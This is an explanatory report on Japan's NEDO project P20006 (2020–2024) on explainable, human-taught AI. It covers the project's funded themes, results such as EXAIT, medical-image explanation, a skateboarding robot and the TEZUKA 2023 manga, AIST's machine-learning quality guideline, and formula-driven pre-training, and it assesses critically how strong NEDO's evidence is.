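# NEDO's project on next-generation AI that evolves with humans, 2020–2024

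## How NEDO set up the project and chose the participants

The Technology Development Project on Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence Evolving Together With Humans (project code P20006) was a Japanese public research programme that ran from fiscal 2020 to the end of fiscal 2024 in March 2025. It cost 13.85 billion yen. Universities, public institutes and companies worked on AI systems that explain their results and improve with what people teach them, and on methods for checking the quality of AI and building it from little data. The New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO) planned the project, selected the participants and paid their costs in full.

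NEDO is a public agency, founded in 1980, that turns the industrial policy of the economy ministry (METI) into research projects and pays companies, universities and institutes to carry them out. Its 2016 budget was about 129.8 billion yen and it had 919 staff, according to *プロジェクト概要と次世代人工知能技術開発への期待*, a talk by 関根 (Sekine) on an earlier NEDO programme.

That earlier programme, on core technology for next-generation AI and robots, ran from fiscal 2015 to 2019 and cost 16.3 billion yen. NEDO wanted to bring scattered Japanese AI researchers together with data and computing power, because large American and Chinese IT companies already had all three. The site was a new AI research centre at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research institute. For robots, NEDO funded sensors, actuators and the integration of whole machines. By the end of the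 programme, the centre had built 99 software modules and published 55 of them, and several robot teams were selling products.

The outside reviewers rated the research higher than its commercial prospects. On a scale from 0 to 3, they gave the programme 2.9 for necessity, 2.7 for management, 2.7 for results and 2.0 for the outlook for practical use, according to NEDO's *「次世代人工知能・ロボット中核技術開発」事後評価報告書（案）概要* (2021), a summary of the final evaluation. They found it unclear who would eventually commercialise the technology, and they urged NEDO to bring in committed companies as early as possible. They gave this advice in November 2020, when the successor project was already running, but reviewers at the programme's midpoint had made much the same complaint. NEDO later preferred research groups that included companies, apparently in response to that complaint.

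### Why NEDO wanted a successor

The 2015 programme aimed largely to replace human labour, but the new project began from the kinds of work where replacement was not acceptable. NEDO described three obstacles in its basic plan of January 2020, *「人と共に進化する次世代人工知能に関する技術開発事業」基本計画*.

One was the harm that errors could do. A wrong decision on a loan, a diagnosis or the steering of a car can do far more damage than a poor product recommendation or a misread postcode. NEDO concluded that in medicine and care, transport, finance, manufacturing and education, people could not simply act on an AI system's output. They also had little means of checking it, since deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) produces results without reasons.

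Quality assurance was another obstacle. A self-driving car has to cope with changing weather and pedestrians who step out suddenly, and its software may keep learning after release. Methods for testing conventional software do not suit such a system. NEDO had begun work on this problem in the 2015 programme and carried it over into this project.

The last problem was data. A factory that wants to detect abnormal machine noise may have very few recordings of it. Where data exist, collecting and labelling them costs money, and so does the computing power for training.

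The project was a response to Japan's ageing population. NEDO cited a projection that one person in three would be 65 or older by 2036. It also noted that companies had been spending less on training each employee since the 1990s. It hoped AI could save labour and help people learn skills faster.

In June 2019, a government council on innovation adopted AI Strategy 2019, which listed the development of "co-evolving AI" as core basic research. This AI would understand context and meaning, handle unexpected events, and improve both its own abilities and people's through their interaction. NEDO's *人と共に進化する次世代人工知能に関する技術開発事業（終了時評価）* (2025), the slides for the project's final evaluation, gives fiscal 2030 as the target date. P20006 would end six years before then, and NEDO described its role as developing basic technology. A parallel NEDO project was to apply AI directly to social problems.

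NEDO judged that Japan was behind other countries at the start of the project and aimed to catch up by the end. That aim looks ambitious given the budget. NEDO's basic plan noted that the American defence research agency DARPA had announced more than 200 billion yen over five years for a campaign that included explainable AI. P20006 had about 7 percent of that amount, although DARPA's campaign also covered much else.

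### What NEDO meant by co-evolution

NEDO used "co-evolution" to mean that people gain new insight from an AI system's inferences, while those inferences become more accurate as the system takes in knowledge from people. Dividing tasks between the system and its user does not count as co-evolution on its own.

Under this definition, an AI system must meet two technical requirements. It must show people the grounds for a result and the steps that led to it, or they learn nothing from it. It must also be able to take in what people know and intend. Junichi Tsujii, the AIST researcher who led the project, explained this second requirement in NEDO's project brochure, *人と共に進化する次世代人工知能に関する技術開発事業 プロジェクト紹介* (2023). Until then, Tsujii wrote, experts had passed their knowledge to AI through the narrow channel of labelled training data. The project was to widen that channel and to bring out the unspoken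 knowledge of skilled workers so that other people could learn it. Tsujii called co-evolution an open-ended ambition that nobody would realise quickly, and the funded research a first step.

Under the definition, people learn from working with a system, and the system improves because of them. Both parts could be tested, but NEDO's target for the whole project concerned only the share of themes that reached product development.

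### Research items, themes and participants

NEDO divided the work into three research items. Item 1, AI that evolves with people, was by far the largest and had four parts:

- Part 1-1 was to produce a general framework: which subsystems a co-evolving AI system needs, what each does, and how they exchange information with one another and with the outside world.
- Part 1-2 covered explainable AI, which had to show the grounds for its results without losing the accuracy that the task required.
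- Part 1-3 covered AI that learns from human intentions and knowledge. Its sources could be manuals, the habits of skilled workers, or signals such as gaze, tone of voice and pulse.
- Part 1-4, a database of retail products, joined in 2022.

Items 2 and 3, on AI quality and on AI that is easy to build, were meant to help bring the systems from item 1 into practical use.

NEDO calls each funded piece of research a theme. The table follows the October 2025 participant list and shortens the names given on NEDO's English project page, *Technology Development Project on Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence Evolving Together With Humans*.

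| Part | Theme | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1-1 | Cyborg AI (control of agile robots) | Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute International (ATR) |
| 1-1 | Human-centred AI in the real world: framework | AIST, NS Solutions |
| 1-2 | EXAIT, explanations for school learners | Kyoto University, Uchida Yoko |
| 1-2 | Human-centred AI: explanation in images and words | AIST, Keio University, Chubu University |
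| 1-2 | Explainable AI from evolutionary machine intelligence | Yokohama National University, Tokyo Medical University, Kewpie |
| 1-2 and 1-3 | Interaction AI for childcare and child development | Osaka University, University of Electro-Communications, ChiCaRo |
| 1-2 | Online language learning | Waseda University |
| 1-2 | Explaining deep learning with modular models | Tokyo Institute of Technology, GE Healthcare Japan |
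| 1-3 | Support for creating stories | Keio University, Future University Hakodate, University of Electro-Communications, Kyoto Tachibana, Rikkyo, Tezuka Productions, Historia, Ales |
| 1-3 | Human-centred AI: interpreting data in context | AIST |
| 1-3 | Tacit knowledge of skilled workers | Kyoto University, AIST, Mitsubishi Electric |
| 1-3 | AI online education platform (ended fiscal 2021) | Cognitive Research Labs, Kyoto University |
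| 1-3 | Semantic authoring (documents as graphs) | Oki Electric, Tohoku University, Nagoya Institute of Technology, RIKEN |
| 1-3 | Crystal growth for semiconductors | Nagoya University, AIST |
| 1-3 | Design of molecular robots in virtual reality | Kansai University, Kyoto University, Molecular Robotics Research Institute |
| 1-3 | Patient Journey, for clinical trials (ended fiscal 2021) | SUSMED |
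| 1-4 | Product-image database (from July 2022) | Arthur D. Little Japan, SoftBank, Panasonic Connect, ロボット小売社会実装研究機構 (a company for introducing robots into retail) |
| 2 | Quality metrics and testbed (to fiscal 2023) | AIST |
| 3 | Human-centred AI: AI that is easy to build | AIST, AI Medical Service |

The table has 19 rows, the number NEDO used when it measured the project against its target. NEDO's *人と共に進化する次世代人工知能に関する技術開発事業（終了時評価）*, a short evaluation sheet with the same title as the slides, puts the number of themes selected through open calls at 20, and the participant list in the slides also has 20 lines. NEDO does not explain the difference. The most likely reason is that the childcare theme spans two parts and so takes up two lines in that list.

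Even the figure of 19 overstates the number of separate proposals, because the four "human-centred AI" rows come from one large AIST proposal that NEDO split across the research items. AIST appears in seven of the 19 rows and was the only participant in item 2.

### Contracts, consortia and outside experts

All of the work was contract research, and NEDO paid the full cost, so companies did not have to contribute their own money. NEDO justified this by the risk, since the technology was far from the market and no company was likely to develop it alone. Participants generally kept the intellectual property. They could also revise their intermediate goals as the field changed, as long as they kept to the original problem.

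Although NEDO was funding basic research, it also considered the market when choosing participants. In parts 1-2 and 1-3, where the themes had identifiable customers, it favoured groups that included companies, including start-ups. Ten of the 14 themes in those two parts had at least one company. NEDO expected the results of such themes to reach users through partner firms or new ventures. For the more general work in part 1-1 and items 2 and 3, it expected published software, joint research and consortia.

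Tsujii had led the AI part of the 2015 programme, and his institute had the largest role in the new one. On NEDO's side, Shibata (芝田兆史) managed the project from 2022, as the third official in that post. The two sides met in person every month.

A committee of eight experts from outside NEDO reviewed the themes each year, usually in December. Hideyuki Nakashima, president of Sapporo City University, chaired it, and the other members came from universities, public institutes, Fujitsu and an Omron research company. Two of them worked at Keio and Kyoto, universities that also held contracts in the project. Between July and October, one to three committee members visited each research site with NEDO staff and a specialist in intellectual property, and gave advice during the visit. The themes the committee rated highest received extra money the following spring.

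NEDO's own staff scored the themes in the same way, and NEDO reports that their scores did not diverge from the experts'. This is a modest check, since the staff had gone on the same visits.

Spending was 2.704 billion yen in fiscal 2020, 2.955 billion in 2021, 3.414 billion in 2022, 2.420 billion in 2023 and 2.356 billion in 2024. NEDO's *2024年度実施方針*, the implementation plan for fiscal 2024, gives slightly different figures for the first three years, with differences of at most 92 million yen. NEDO did not break the totals down by research area, such as explainable AI, quality or training methods, because some themes fell under more than one.

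### The stage gate and the product-image database

NEDO planned from the outset to hold a stage gate for item 1, a review to decide by March 2022 which themes could continue. The aim was to drop weak themes early and concentrate the budget on the rest. Two of the 16 themes then in item 1 failed the review.

One was the AI online education platform of Cognitive Research Labs and Kyoto University, which was to analyse textbooks and course records together and recommend material to each student. The other was SUSMED's Patient Journey, a system for analysing the treatment histories of people with rare diseases so that specialists could choose suitable patients for clinical trials. Both themes included a company, so commercial participation alone was not enough to pass the gate. In the evaluation slides, NEDO states the gate's general purpose but gives no reasons for these two decisions.

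In the same period NEDO enlarged the project. *「人と共に進化する次世代人工知能に関する技術開発事業」基本計画*, the basic plan as revised in February 2022, contains a new part 1-4, and work on it began that July. A robot that stocks shelves or picks goods has to recognise thousands of products and know their shapes, and ordinary product registries with flat pictures do not hold enough information for that. So NEDO wanted a shared database with three-dimensional data and descriptions of the contents, which many retailers, wholesalers and manufacturers could use. Because time was short, it appointed a separate sub-manager and a second committee of six experts.

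The participants built an imaging device that takes several hundred pictures of each product, enough to train image recognition or generate a 3D model. They stored the pictures in a database and developed a registry service for companies to exchange product information and images. They ran trials with retail and logistics companies, showed the system at the Retailtech Japan trade fair in 2025, and worked with the Japanese body responsible for GS1, the international system of product codes. NEDO describes applications in checkout, shelf management, automatic restocking and the inspection of incoming goods, but its slides don't include the number of products in the database or any measurement of how much the images improved a robot's work.

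The database fits poorly under "AI that evolves with people". Nothing in its design involves people learning from the system or the system learning from people. It is shared infrastructure for retail robots, and NEDO funded it for that use. NEDO argued that the database would open more tasks to co-evolving systems, but in the final slides it also presented the addition as a response to the problem of making AI easy to build, which item 3 covered.

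## Building AI that explains itself and learns from people

Fourteen themes in research item 1 continued after the stage gate, not counting the retail database. The four below used very different kinds of human input. Pupils explained how they had solved a problem, and doctors supplied the features they look for in a scan. Researchers recorded the muscle activity and brain waves of people in motion, and manga creators steered a story generator. NEDO's final reports cover each outcome in a few lines, mostly without sample sizes, which limits the conclusions they can support.

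### EXAIT: recommending problems and giving the reason

Existing software that recommends exercises usually uses a pupil's right and wrong answers to estimate the pupil's level and the difficulty of each problem, then picks the next one. Kyoto University and Uchida Yoko, a school supplier, wanted to fix two weaknesses in this method. A wrong answer does not show where the pupil made the mistake, and a pupil who sees no point in a recommended problem has little reason to try it. They built EXAIT (Educational Explainable AI Tools) on the university's existing platform for collecting and analysing learning records.

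According to NEDO's 2023 brochure, EXAIT was meant to use textbooks and other materials to map the ideas in a subject and the links between them. It would then use a pupil's past answers to build a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities, here for whether the pupil has mastered each idea. Every new answer would change these probabilities.

An example with invented numbers shows the calculation. Suppose the network gives a pupil a 50 percent chance of knowing how to factorise. Pupils who know how get a certain question wrong 10 percent of the time, and pupils who don't get it wrong 80 percent of the time. If this pupil gets it wrong, the probability that they can factorise falls to:

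0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.11

Because the ideas are linked, the estimate for quadratic equations, which often require factorising, falls as well.

But the pupil may understand factorising and have simply dropped a minus sign. So the pupil describes how they worked through the problem, and EXAIT analyses the description to find the step that caused the trouble. It corrects the network, recommends a problem on that step and tells the pupil why. It also records which explanation it gave, to what kind of pupil and when, and what the pupil did next, so that later explanations can improve.

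The researchers tested EXAIT in three junior high schools and six high schools. They found no correlation between the number of problems pupils solved and their understanding, but they found a statistically significant positive correlation between clicks on recommended problems and improvement in understanding. Teachers' workload also appeared to fall. NEDO does not say in its final slides how the researchers measured understanding. It also does not give the number of pupils or the size of the correlation, which matter because even a very weak correlation can be statistically significant with enough pupils.

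Kazuhiro Ueda, a cognitive scientist at the University of Tokyo who chaired the final evaluation, asked what the two findings meant. NEDO answered that working through problems indiscriminately does not raise understanding, but that the pupils who followed the recommendations did improve. It concluded that the technology was effective.

That conclusion goes too far, because keener pupils may click more and also learn more for other reasons, such as paying attention in class. The first finding counts somewhat against this explanation, since keen pupils would presumably solve more problems too, and the pupils who solved more did not understand more. Still, clicking may reflect a more specific trait, such as a pupil's awareness of their own weak points.

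The two correlations also use different outcomes, the level of understanding in one and its improvement in the other. A pupil who starts with a low level of understanding has more room to improve and may also receive more recommendations. A click shows only that a pupil opened a problem.

A better test would randomly assign some pupils to receive EXAIT's recommendations and others to receive the same number of ordinary problems. A third group could receive the recommendations without the reasons for them. That group matters most because the reasons are the new part of EXAIT, and the results from the nine schools do not show whether they helped.

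### Four levels of explanation for medical images

If a neural network classifies a growth on a scan as benign without an explanation, a doctor has no grounds for accepting or rejecting the result. The Institute of Science Tokyo (formerly Tokyo Institute of Technology) and GE Healthcare Japan tried to solve this by dividing a deep learning model into modules with narrower tasks, which are easier to analyse than one large model. They then planned to match modules to known image-processing steps or measurable features, and to replace modules with existing models where possible.

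The team set itself four levels of explanation, so that it could define its targets and measure progress. In its written answers to the evaluators, NEDO explained that the lower two levels mainly help developers and the upper two help users. Here is how they might apply to an invented case, a chest scan with a small growth that the system judges to be benign:

- Level 1 is explanation by visualisation. The developer sees an image in which the growth and its edge light up, because they influenced the result most. Various methods for this existed before the project began.
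- Level 2 is explanation by function. The developer learns what the parts of the network do: one group of neurons traces the outline of the growth, and another responds to the density inside it.
- Level 3 is explanation by features. The doctor sees the judgement in terms that specialists use. The growth has a smooth outline and even density, which are often signs that it is benign.
- Level 4 is explanation in natural language. The system writes an entry for the patient's medical record, much as a doctor would: a small growth with a smooth outline and even density, probably benign.

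The doctors contribute their expertise through the features they look for and the findings they write in medical records. In return, the AI system gives them a diagnosis with reasons. NEDO's 2023 brochure compares the system to a senior doctor whom a junior colleague can ask to explain a decision.

The results in the final slides concern the first two levels. The researchers developed a method that visualises a modular network and uses clustering to group its neurons automatically by function. They showed that they could represent the network as a set of essential functions. NEDO calls this the world's first method that can completely explain the functions of the neurons in a deep learning model. This is a very strong claim, but NEDO does not give the size of the network or describe how the researchers checked that the explanation was complete. The work won a Cum Laude award at the 2024 meeting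 of the Radiological Society of North America.

For levels 3 and 4, the slides state the aim but give no results. The team had also planned to build a prototype and measure its effect on diagnosis in experiments with doctors at university hospitals, but NEDO does not report an outcome for these experiments.

The experiments with doctors are important because a fluent explanation can mislead. A system that learns from doctors' reports may write a convincing sentence about a smooth outline when the network relied on something irrelevant, such as a mark left by the scanner. The explanation would then make the doctor trust a wrong diagnosis more. A good experiment would therefore include cases in which the system is wrong and test whether the explanation helps doctors notice the error.

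### Cyborg AI: from human movement to a skateboarding robot

The Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute International (ATR) wanted robots to work beside people in factories, deliveries, care and dangerous jobs, and to react about as quickly as people do. Its approach was to learn from human movement, in four steps:

1. Researchers record how people control their bodies. They measure muscle activity, pressure under the feet and brain waves during movement.
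2. They extract basic units of movement from these recordings.
3. They transfer the units to a robot. They cannot simply copy them, because a robot has different joints, proportions and weight, and the same posture could make it fall over.
4. They combine the units into a sequence that achieves a goal.

According to NEDO's brochure, ATR also planned to feed in brain signals at the last step to make the robot's movements more inventive. By optimising the movement on a machine, the researchers hoped to work out advice on how people could move better.

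Ueda asked why researchers who wanted robots for factories and care had chosen skateboarding as the test. NEDO replied that many robots slow down when they need more time to respond. A skateboarder cannot do that, because the board keeps rolling and the rider must constantly adjust. A robot that can skateboard has therefore met a harder requirement than those of most factory work.

NEDO reports that the robot performed three manoeuvres stably: pumping (gaining speed by bending and straightening the legs), a roll-in (riding down into a ramp from the top) and a slalom (weaving from side to side). These are impressive movements for a robot, but NEDO gives no success rates and no comparison with a robot that had learned without human data. Robots can also learn agile movements by trial and error in simulation, so without that comparison nobody can tell how much the human recordings contributed.

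Skateboarding also does not test cooperation, the other half of ATR's aim. The robot rides alone, so the test covers fast control of its own body but not tasks such as handing a tool to a worker or helping a patient stand up. NEDO expects a robot with knowledge of how people move, and of their physical limits, to be safer in such situations. It also told the evaluators that the analysis had been shown to help assess and improve people's motor ability, which it presented as an example of co-evolution, but it gave no measurement of the improvement.

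### Story-writing support and the new Black Jack manga

Keio University and its partners, including Tezuka Productions, continued the work of TEZUKA 2020, an earlier experiment that used AI to help make a manga in the style of Osamu Tezuka, one of Japan's best-known manga artists. The researchers had only about three months for that experiment, and many problems remained unsolved.

Their new system was meant to cover most of the process of making a story. They analysed a large collection of existing works from several genres in a common format, and combined the order of events in each plot with the rise and fall of emotion. The system could use this analysis to suggest a genre and structure that suited a creator's requirements. It was then meant to generate a plot, design characters, simulate scenes in 3D and produce rough page layouts. NEDO's final slides describe only the plot and character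 parts.

In the version described there, the creator chooses settings that determine the story's direction. The system combines the team's earlier plot-generation method with a large language model (LLM) to produce a story structure. A second system quickly generates designs for new characters, which have to fit the plot but also vary enough to go beyond what the creator had in mind.

The team tested the approach in TEZUKA 2023, a project to make a new episode of *Black Jack*, Tezuka's manga about an unlicensed surgeon. It announced the project in June 2023 and presented the finished work in November. Five groups of creators used the AI to develop story proposals, and then everyone met and chose one. The creators of that proposal improved it with the AI over many rounds. The AI supplied plots and character designs, and people decided what to keep and drew the final artwork.

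The researchers then interviewed the five groups. NEDO told the evaluators that the creators found the AI useful for coming up with new plot turns. They also noticed new ideas while going back and forth with the system, much as people do when discussing an idea with a colleague.

This is reasonable evidence that professional creators found the system helpful. However, the theme had the more ambitious goal of generating stories that people could hardly come up with alone. When Ueda asked whether the team had achieved this, NEDO referred to the interviews and did not mention any comparison group. A comparison with creators working without AI would have shown whether the system made the stories more original. A comparison with creators using an ordinary chatbot would have been just as useful, because the system relied on models such as GPT-4, which may have provided most of the benefit. Editors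 could then have judged all the proposals without knowing how each group had worked.

NEDO counted 749 media appearances for TEZUKA 2023 and valued them at 2.5 billion yen in advertising, slightly more than the whole project spent in fiscal 2024. It concluded that TEZUKA 2023 had shown the public that AI could support human creativity as well as efficiency. But these figures measure attention, and a new *Black Jack* made with AI would have attracted attention whether or not it was good. NEDO does not report what readers thought of the story.

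### How ChatGPT changed the plans

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two months after the project's midpoint. The following month, a member of NEDO's expert committee warned the story-writing team that it was becoming difficult to compete with such powerful models. The member suggested patenting ways to steer them towards distinctive and creative content.

The team changed its plan and built GPT-4 and similar models into its system, and the committee considered the change necessary and reasonable. NEDO provided extra money so that the team could run an early trial of a full production, TEZUKA 2023, in fiscal 2023.

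NEDO reports that four other themes, which it does not name, added an LLM at the last step. Their own systems still produced the results, which the LLM put into plain words for the user. This was sensible because the researchers could keep the systems they had spent two years developing and no longer had to write software that phrased explanations well.

An LLM used this way has only the information that the underlying system passes on, and it may fill a gap with a plausible reason that played no part in the result. To detect this, researchers would have to compare its explanations with the system's actual grounds, but NEDO does not mention such a check. The change made results easier for people to understand, but it did not give the systems a new way to learn from people.

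NEDO also responded to generative AI by commissioning a study of copyright in AI-generated works, which it shared with the participants. AIST extended its work on quality management to generative AI.

### Other themes in item 1

NEDO's final slides also report results from three other themes. Waseda University's English tutor, LANG-X, talks with learners, places them on the European scale from A1 to C2 and shows them their strengths and weaknesses in areas such as fluency, vocabulary and pronunciation. Kyoto University, AIST and Mitsubishi Electric built a training system from interviews with skilled workers and analysis of their movements. At the mould maker IBUKI, it helped non-experts learn in three months a skill they had failed to learn in three years of practice. Nagoya University and AIST developed a model of semiconductor crystal growth that runs 10,000 times faster than ordinary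 simulation. They asked operators to compare pairs of results so that the model could learn what the operators were aiming for, and the settings it found produced very stable silicon carbide crystals.

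## Checking AI quality and training with less data

Research items 2 and 3 dealt with quality assurance and the shortage of data, two of the obstacles NEDO had described in its basic plan. AIST did most of the work and openly released the main results, a guideline for managing the quality of machine learning and a method of training image recognition on computer-generated pictures based on formulas.

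### Working back from what users need

AIST wrote the guideline with the National Institute of Informatics and a committee of experts from companies and universities. The first edition came out in June 2020 and the fourth, *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン 第 4 版*, in December 2023. Companies can choose whether to use it. It mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labeled with the correct answer.

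Programmers of ordinary software have to think of each situation in order to write a rule for it. A machine learning model instead learns its rules from data. If the developers overlook a situation when they plan the data, they will probably leave it out of both training and testing, and discover the gap only in a final trial or in use. AIST therefore puts much of the quality work before training.

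Developers start with "quality in use", which is what the whole product must do for its users. From this they derive the "external quality" of the machine learning component, which is what it must provide to the rest of the product. They then derive "internal qualities", the properties of the data, model and software that they can check directly.

For example, a delivery robot might drive along pavements and use a camera to detect pedestrians. Quality in use means that the robot does not hit people. External quality means that the detector finds people in any weather and light the robot may encounter. One internal quality is that the training data contain enough images of people in the rain at night.

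### Setting the required levels

AIST lists five external qualities. Four of them have levels, and the developers choose one for each:

| External quality | Levels | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Risk avoidance (safety) | AISL 0, 0.1, 0.2, 1, 2, 3, 4 | AISL 1, if it could seriously injure someone but a remote operator can stop it |
| AI performance | AIPL 0, 1, 2 | AIPL 2, if the contract requires a fixed detection rate |
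| Fairness | AIFL 0, 1, 2 | AIFL 0, because equal detection counts as a safety matter here |
| Privacy | AIPrL 0, 1, 2 | AIPrL 1, if the law requires the developers to protect images of passers-by |
| AI security | None | An assessment of possible attacks, such as clothing with a pattern that fools the detector |

The safety level (AISL) depends on how bad the harm could be and whether a person can prevent it. If a person had to confirm every movement of the robot, AISL 0.2 would be enough. If the robot could kill someone, the developers would first apply IEC 61508, the international standard for functional safety (safety that depends on a control system working correctly), and then carry over the resulting level.

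Developers can also lower the requirement by one level if conventional software corrects the model's mistakes. For example, a simple program could stop the robot whenever a distance sensor registers an obstacle. They would have to verify that program by ordinary methods.

The fairness entry reflects AIST's decision to treat a detector that misses children more often than adults as a safety problem, so that the detector has to work well for everyone. If AIST treated this as a fairness problem, developers could meet the target by making the detector worse at finding adults.

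The guideline is least complete for the most dangerous uses. AIST has left the additional requirements for AISL 2 and above for later work. For AISL 3 and 4, it advises developers to redesign the whole system to depend less on the model. This caution is sensible, but NEDO started the project partly because of self-driving cars and medicine, where errors can kill.

### Turning a level into checks

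The developers now translate the levels into requirements for 14 internal qualities, in five groups:

| Group | Internal qualities | Example for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| A: design | A-0 sufficiency of problem analysis; A-1 sufficiency of problem domain analysis; A-2 coverage of distinguished problem cases | List the weather, light and kinds of pedestrian it may meet |
| B: dataset | B-1 coverage of dataset; B-2 uniformity of datasets; B-3 adequacy of data; B-4 external-quality-dependent adequacy of datasets | Count the images of children at night and check the labels |
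| C: model | C-1 correctness of the trained model; C-2 stability of the trained model; C-3 external-quality-dependent adequacy of the trained model | Measure how often it misses people in new images |
| D: software | D-1 reliability of underlying software system; D-2 other reliability of the program | Check that it responds in time and does not run out of memory |
| E: operation | E-0 continuous monitoring and recording; E-1 maintainability of quality during operation | Record near misses and retest after each update |

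Most of these have three requirement levels. AISL 0.1 leads to Lv 1, AISL 0.2 to Lv 2 and AISL 1 to Lv 3. For A-1, developers record the main causes of poor quality at Lv 1 and analyse the risks systematically at Lv 2. At Lv 3 they also study earlier work on similar systems and use methods such as fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back to its possible causes.

The hardest part is deciding which situations the data must cover. If the robot's developers choose ten attributes, such as weather, light and the pedestrian's age, with four values each, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, far too many to photograph. AIST uses pairwise coverage, a method from software testing. The data must include every pair of values, such as night with fog, but not every full combination. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, each with 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, so the data must cover only 45 × 16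 = 720 pairs of values.

Pairwise coverage can still leave gaps. A dataset may contain adults in fog at night, children on clear nights and children in fog by day, but no child in fog at night. At Lv 3, developers must therefore choose a criterion that suits the risk. If they require every combination of three values, the number of cases rises to 7,680.

The developers must also separate impossible situations from rare ones. In Tokyo they can ignore snow in summer but not in winter, when it settles on one or two days a year. If 100,000 images matched the real weather, only about 270 to 550 would show snow. For a safety task, the developers may add many more. A shop that forecasts its sales might not want extra data from snowy days, because training on it can worsen the forecasts for all other days. In the guideline's terms, coverage (B-1) matters more than uniformity (B-2) for the robot,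 while uniformity matters more for the shop.

The people who label the images also need common rules, such as whether to mark a person half hidden behind a van. Before testing, the developers decide how many missed pedestrians and false alarms they will accept, so that they can't adjust the pass mark to fit the result. After release, they keep monitoring the system because the camera may deteriorate or the surroundings may change.

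AIST also warns companies about a common type of contract in which the client supplies the data and asks only for a certain accuracy on them. Under such a contract, the client remains responsible for whether the data suit the product.

AIST treats explanation, the subject of much of the research in item 1, as one possible means of achieving quality, not as one of the external qualities. It notes that even a complete account of a model's calculations does not guarantee that the model will cope with a complicated environment. That is reasonable from a developer's point of view, but users such as the doctors in item 1 need the explanation itself.

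### Qunomon and the international report

AIST also built Qunomon, an open testbed that helps developers follow the guideline. NEDO aimed to combine the techniques for measuring and improving quality in one piece of software, and it reports that AIST released the full version.

Software can automate measurements, such as counting the images in each case or repeating an accuracy test after an update, but people have to decide which attributes matter. Some properties of data, such as whether their source is trustworthy, are also hard to judge from the data alone. NEDO gives no figures for the use of Qunomon.

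AIST designed the guideline to supplement IEC 61508, and its levels, AISL 1 to 4, roughly match that standard's four safety levels. AIST took this work to the international committee for AI standards, which published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI systems, in January 2024. According to NEDO, the committee adopted much of the guideline's content.

TR 5469 is a technical report, which provides information but sets no requirements, although NEDO calls it an international standard. In May 2024 the committee began discussing a technical specification based on it, TS 22440, which would have more authority.

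### Who uses the guideline

NEDO wanted companies to use the guideline to manage the quality of real systems in at least three cases. It reports that there have now been at least ten. It also funded a course of seven sessions over five months, with just over 20 places. By September 2025 the course had run five times, always full, and had taught more than 100 engineers. In July 2024 supporters of the guideline founded the AI Quality Management Initiative, which has about 50 members and collects practical examples.

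These figures show interest, since companies would be unlikely to release engineers for a five-month course they considered useless, but they don't show that the guideline led to better systems. NEDO does not name the companies behind its cases or describe the faults they found. At the final evaluation, NEDO also cited the number of downloads but admitted that it lacked good measures of the effect. A convincing case study would list the faults that the guideline's checks found and the company's usual tests had missed, and state the cost of the extra work.

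NEDO also paid for a companion guide by AIST with five examples, including object detection for self-driving cars and the inspection of metal castings. All five are fictional, and AIST warns that it had too little data to reach its quality targets. The examples follow the guideline's second edition, which did not yet list privacy or AI security as external qualities.

More practical examples come from industrial plants, where Japanese authorities published their own guideline for AI in plant safety in November 2020. The English version from the fire agency FDMA cites the first edition of AIST's guideline. It also quotes a plant owner who relied on AI only for non-critical equipment because nobody had sufficiently assessed its reliability. MHLW's *プラント保安分野AI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改訂*, a summary of the revised version, mentions seven examples from actual assessments. These examples support AIST's approach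 only indirectly, because the assessors were applying the plant guideline.

The *Data quality management guidebook*, which Japan's AI Safety Institute published in May 2026, has an appendix on the fourth edition.

### Generative AI and the next safety project

The guideline works best when a company can inspect the training data, which is usually impossible for a company that builds a service on someone else's large language model. AIST identified two main problems in *機械学習品質マネジメントにおける AI の新潮流への対応*, an annex to the fourth edition: how to divide responsibility between the model's developer and the companies that use it, and what to do when a model reproduces its training data almost unchanged.

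AIST advised companies to choose models whose developers disclose enough information for quality management, which helps only if such developers exist. A company that uses a finished model has no contract that would let it assign quality checks to the model's developer, so it has to do most of the work itself.

NEDO's contract for item 2 ended in March 2024, but AIST continued the work as its own research. That August, 33 people from companies and other organisations discussed the quality of systems based on language models at a two-day workshop in NEDO's course. AIST published a separate guideline for generative AI on 26 May 2025.

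NEDO also funded a new project, outlined in AIST's *NEDO Consignment Business "Research and Development on AI Safety Enhancement"*. It ran from April 2025 to March 2026, and its partners included the company Citadel AI and four universities. They were to develop technology for safe AI products in daily life, further guidelines and standards, and ways to evaluate the safety of data, models and whole systems.

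### Training on images from formulas

Item 3 dealt with the shortage of data. A company with few images can start from a model pre-trained on a large general dataset and fine-tune it on its own images. For image recognition, the general dataset usually consists of photographs from the internet. Using these photographs can infringe other people's rights, and some have wrong labels. In formula-driven supervised learning, a computer generates both the images and the labels, so nobody has to collect or label photographs for pre-training.

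Fractals, shapes whose parts resemble the whole, show how this can work. The computer starts with a point (x, y) and moves it again and again by rules of this form:

x′ = ax + by + e

y′ = cx + dy + f

The six numbers a to f define one rule. Suppose three rules each move the point halfway towards a different corner of a triangle, with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 1). For the corner at (1, 0), a, d and e are 0.5 and the other numbers are 0, so a point at (0.2, 0.4) moves to (0.6, 0.2). If the computer then picks the corner at (0.5, 1), the point moves to (0.55, 0.6). After thousands of random moves, the dots form a triangle full of triangular holes.

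The label comes from the same numbers. The computer labels this shape class 1 and varies the 18 numbers slightly to draw more examples. A very different set of numbers gives class 2. The model learns to tell the classes apart, and the labels always match the formulas.

Recognising class 1 has no practical use in itself, but the hope is that the model learns to pick out edges, curves and shapes, and can then use that skill on real images. NEDO suggests that formula-made images may work better than photographs because they have no distracting backgrounds and fewer labelling errors. It reports higher accuracy with them but gives no figures.

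AIST extended the method to video and sound but still used real data for both. One of its video models uses public videos and formula-generated data. AIST used about 60,000 hours of television recordings for Izanami, a Japanese speech model.

### The endoscopy case

AIST's partner in item 3 was AI Medical Service, a company that develops AI for endoscopy. NEDO reports that a model for supporting diagnosis became as accurate as specialist doctors after fine-tuning on about 9,000 endoscopic images. Such models usually need 50,000 to 100,000 images or more, and even 50,000 may not exist for a rare disease. Using 9,000 would reduce the number needed by at least 80 percent.

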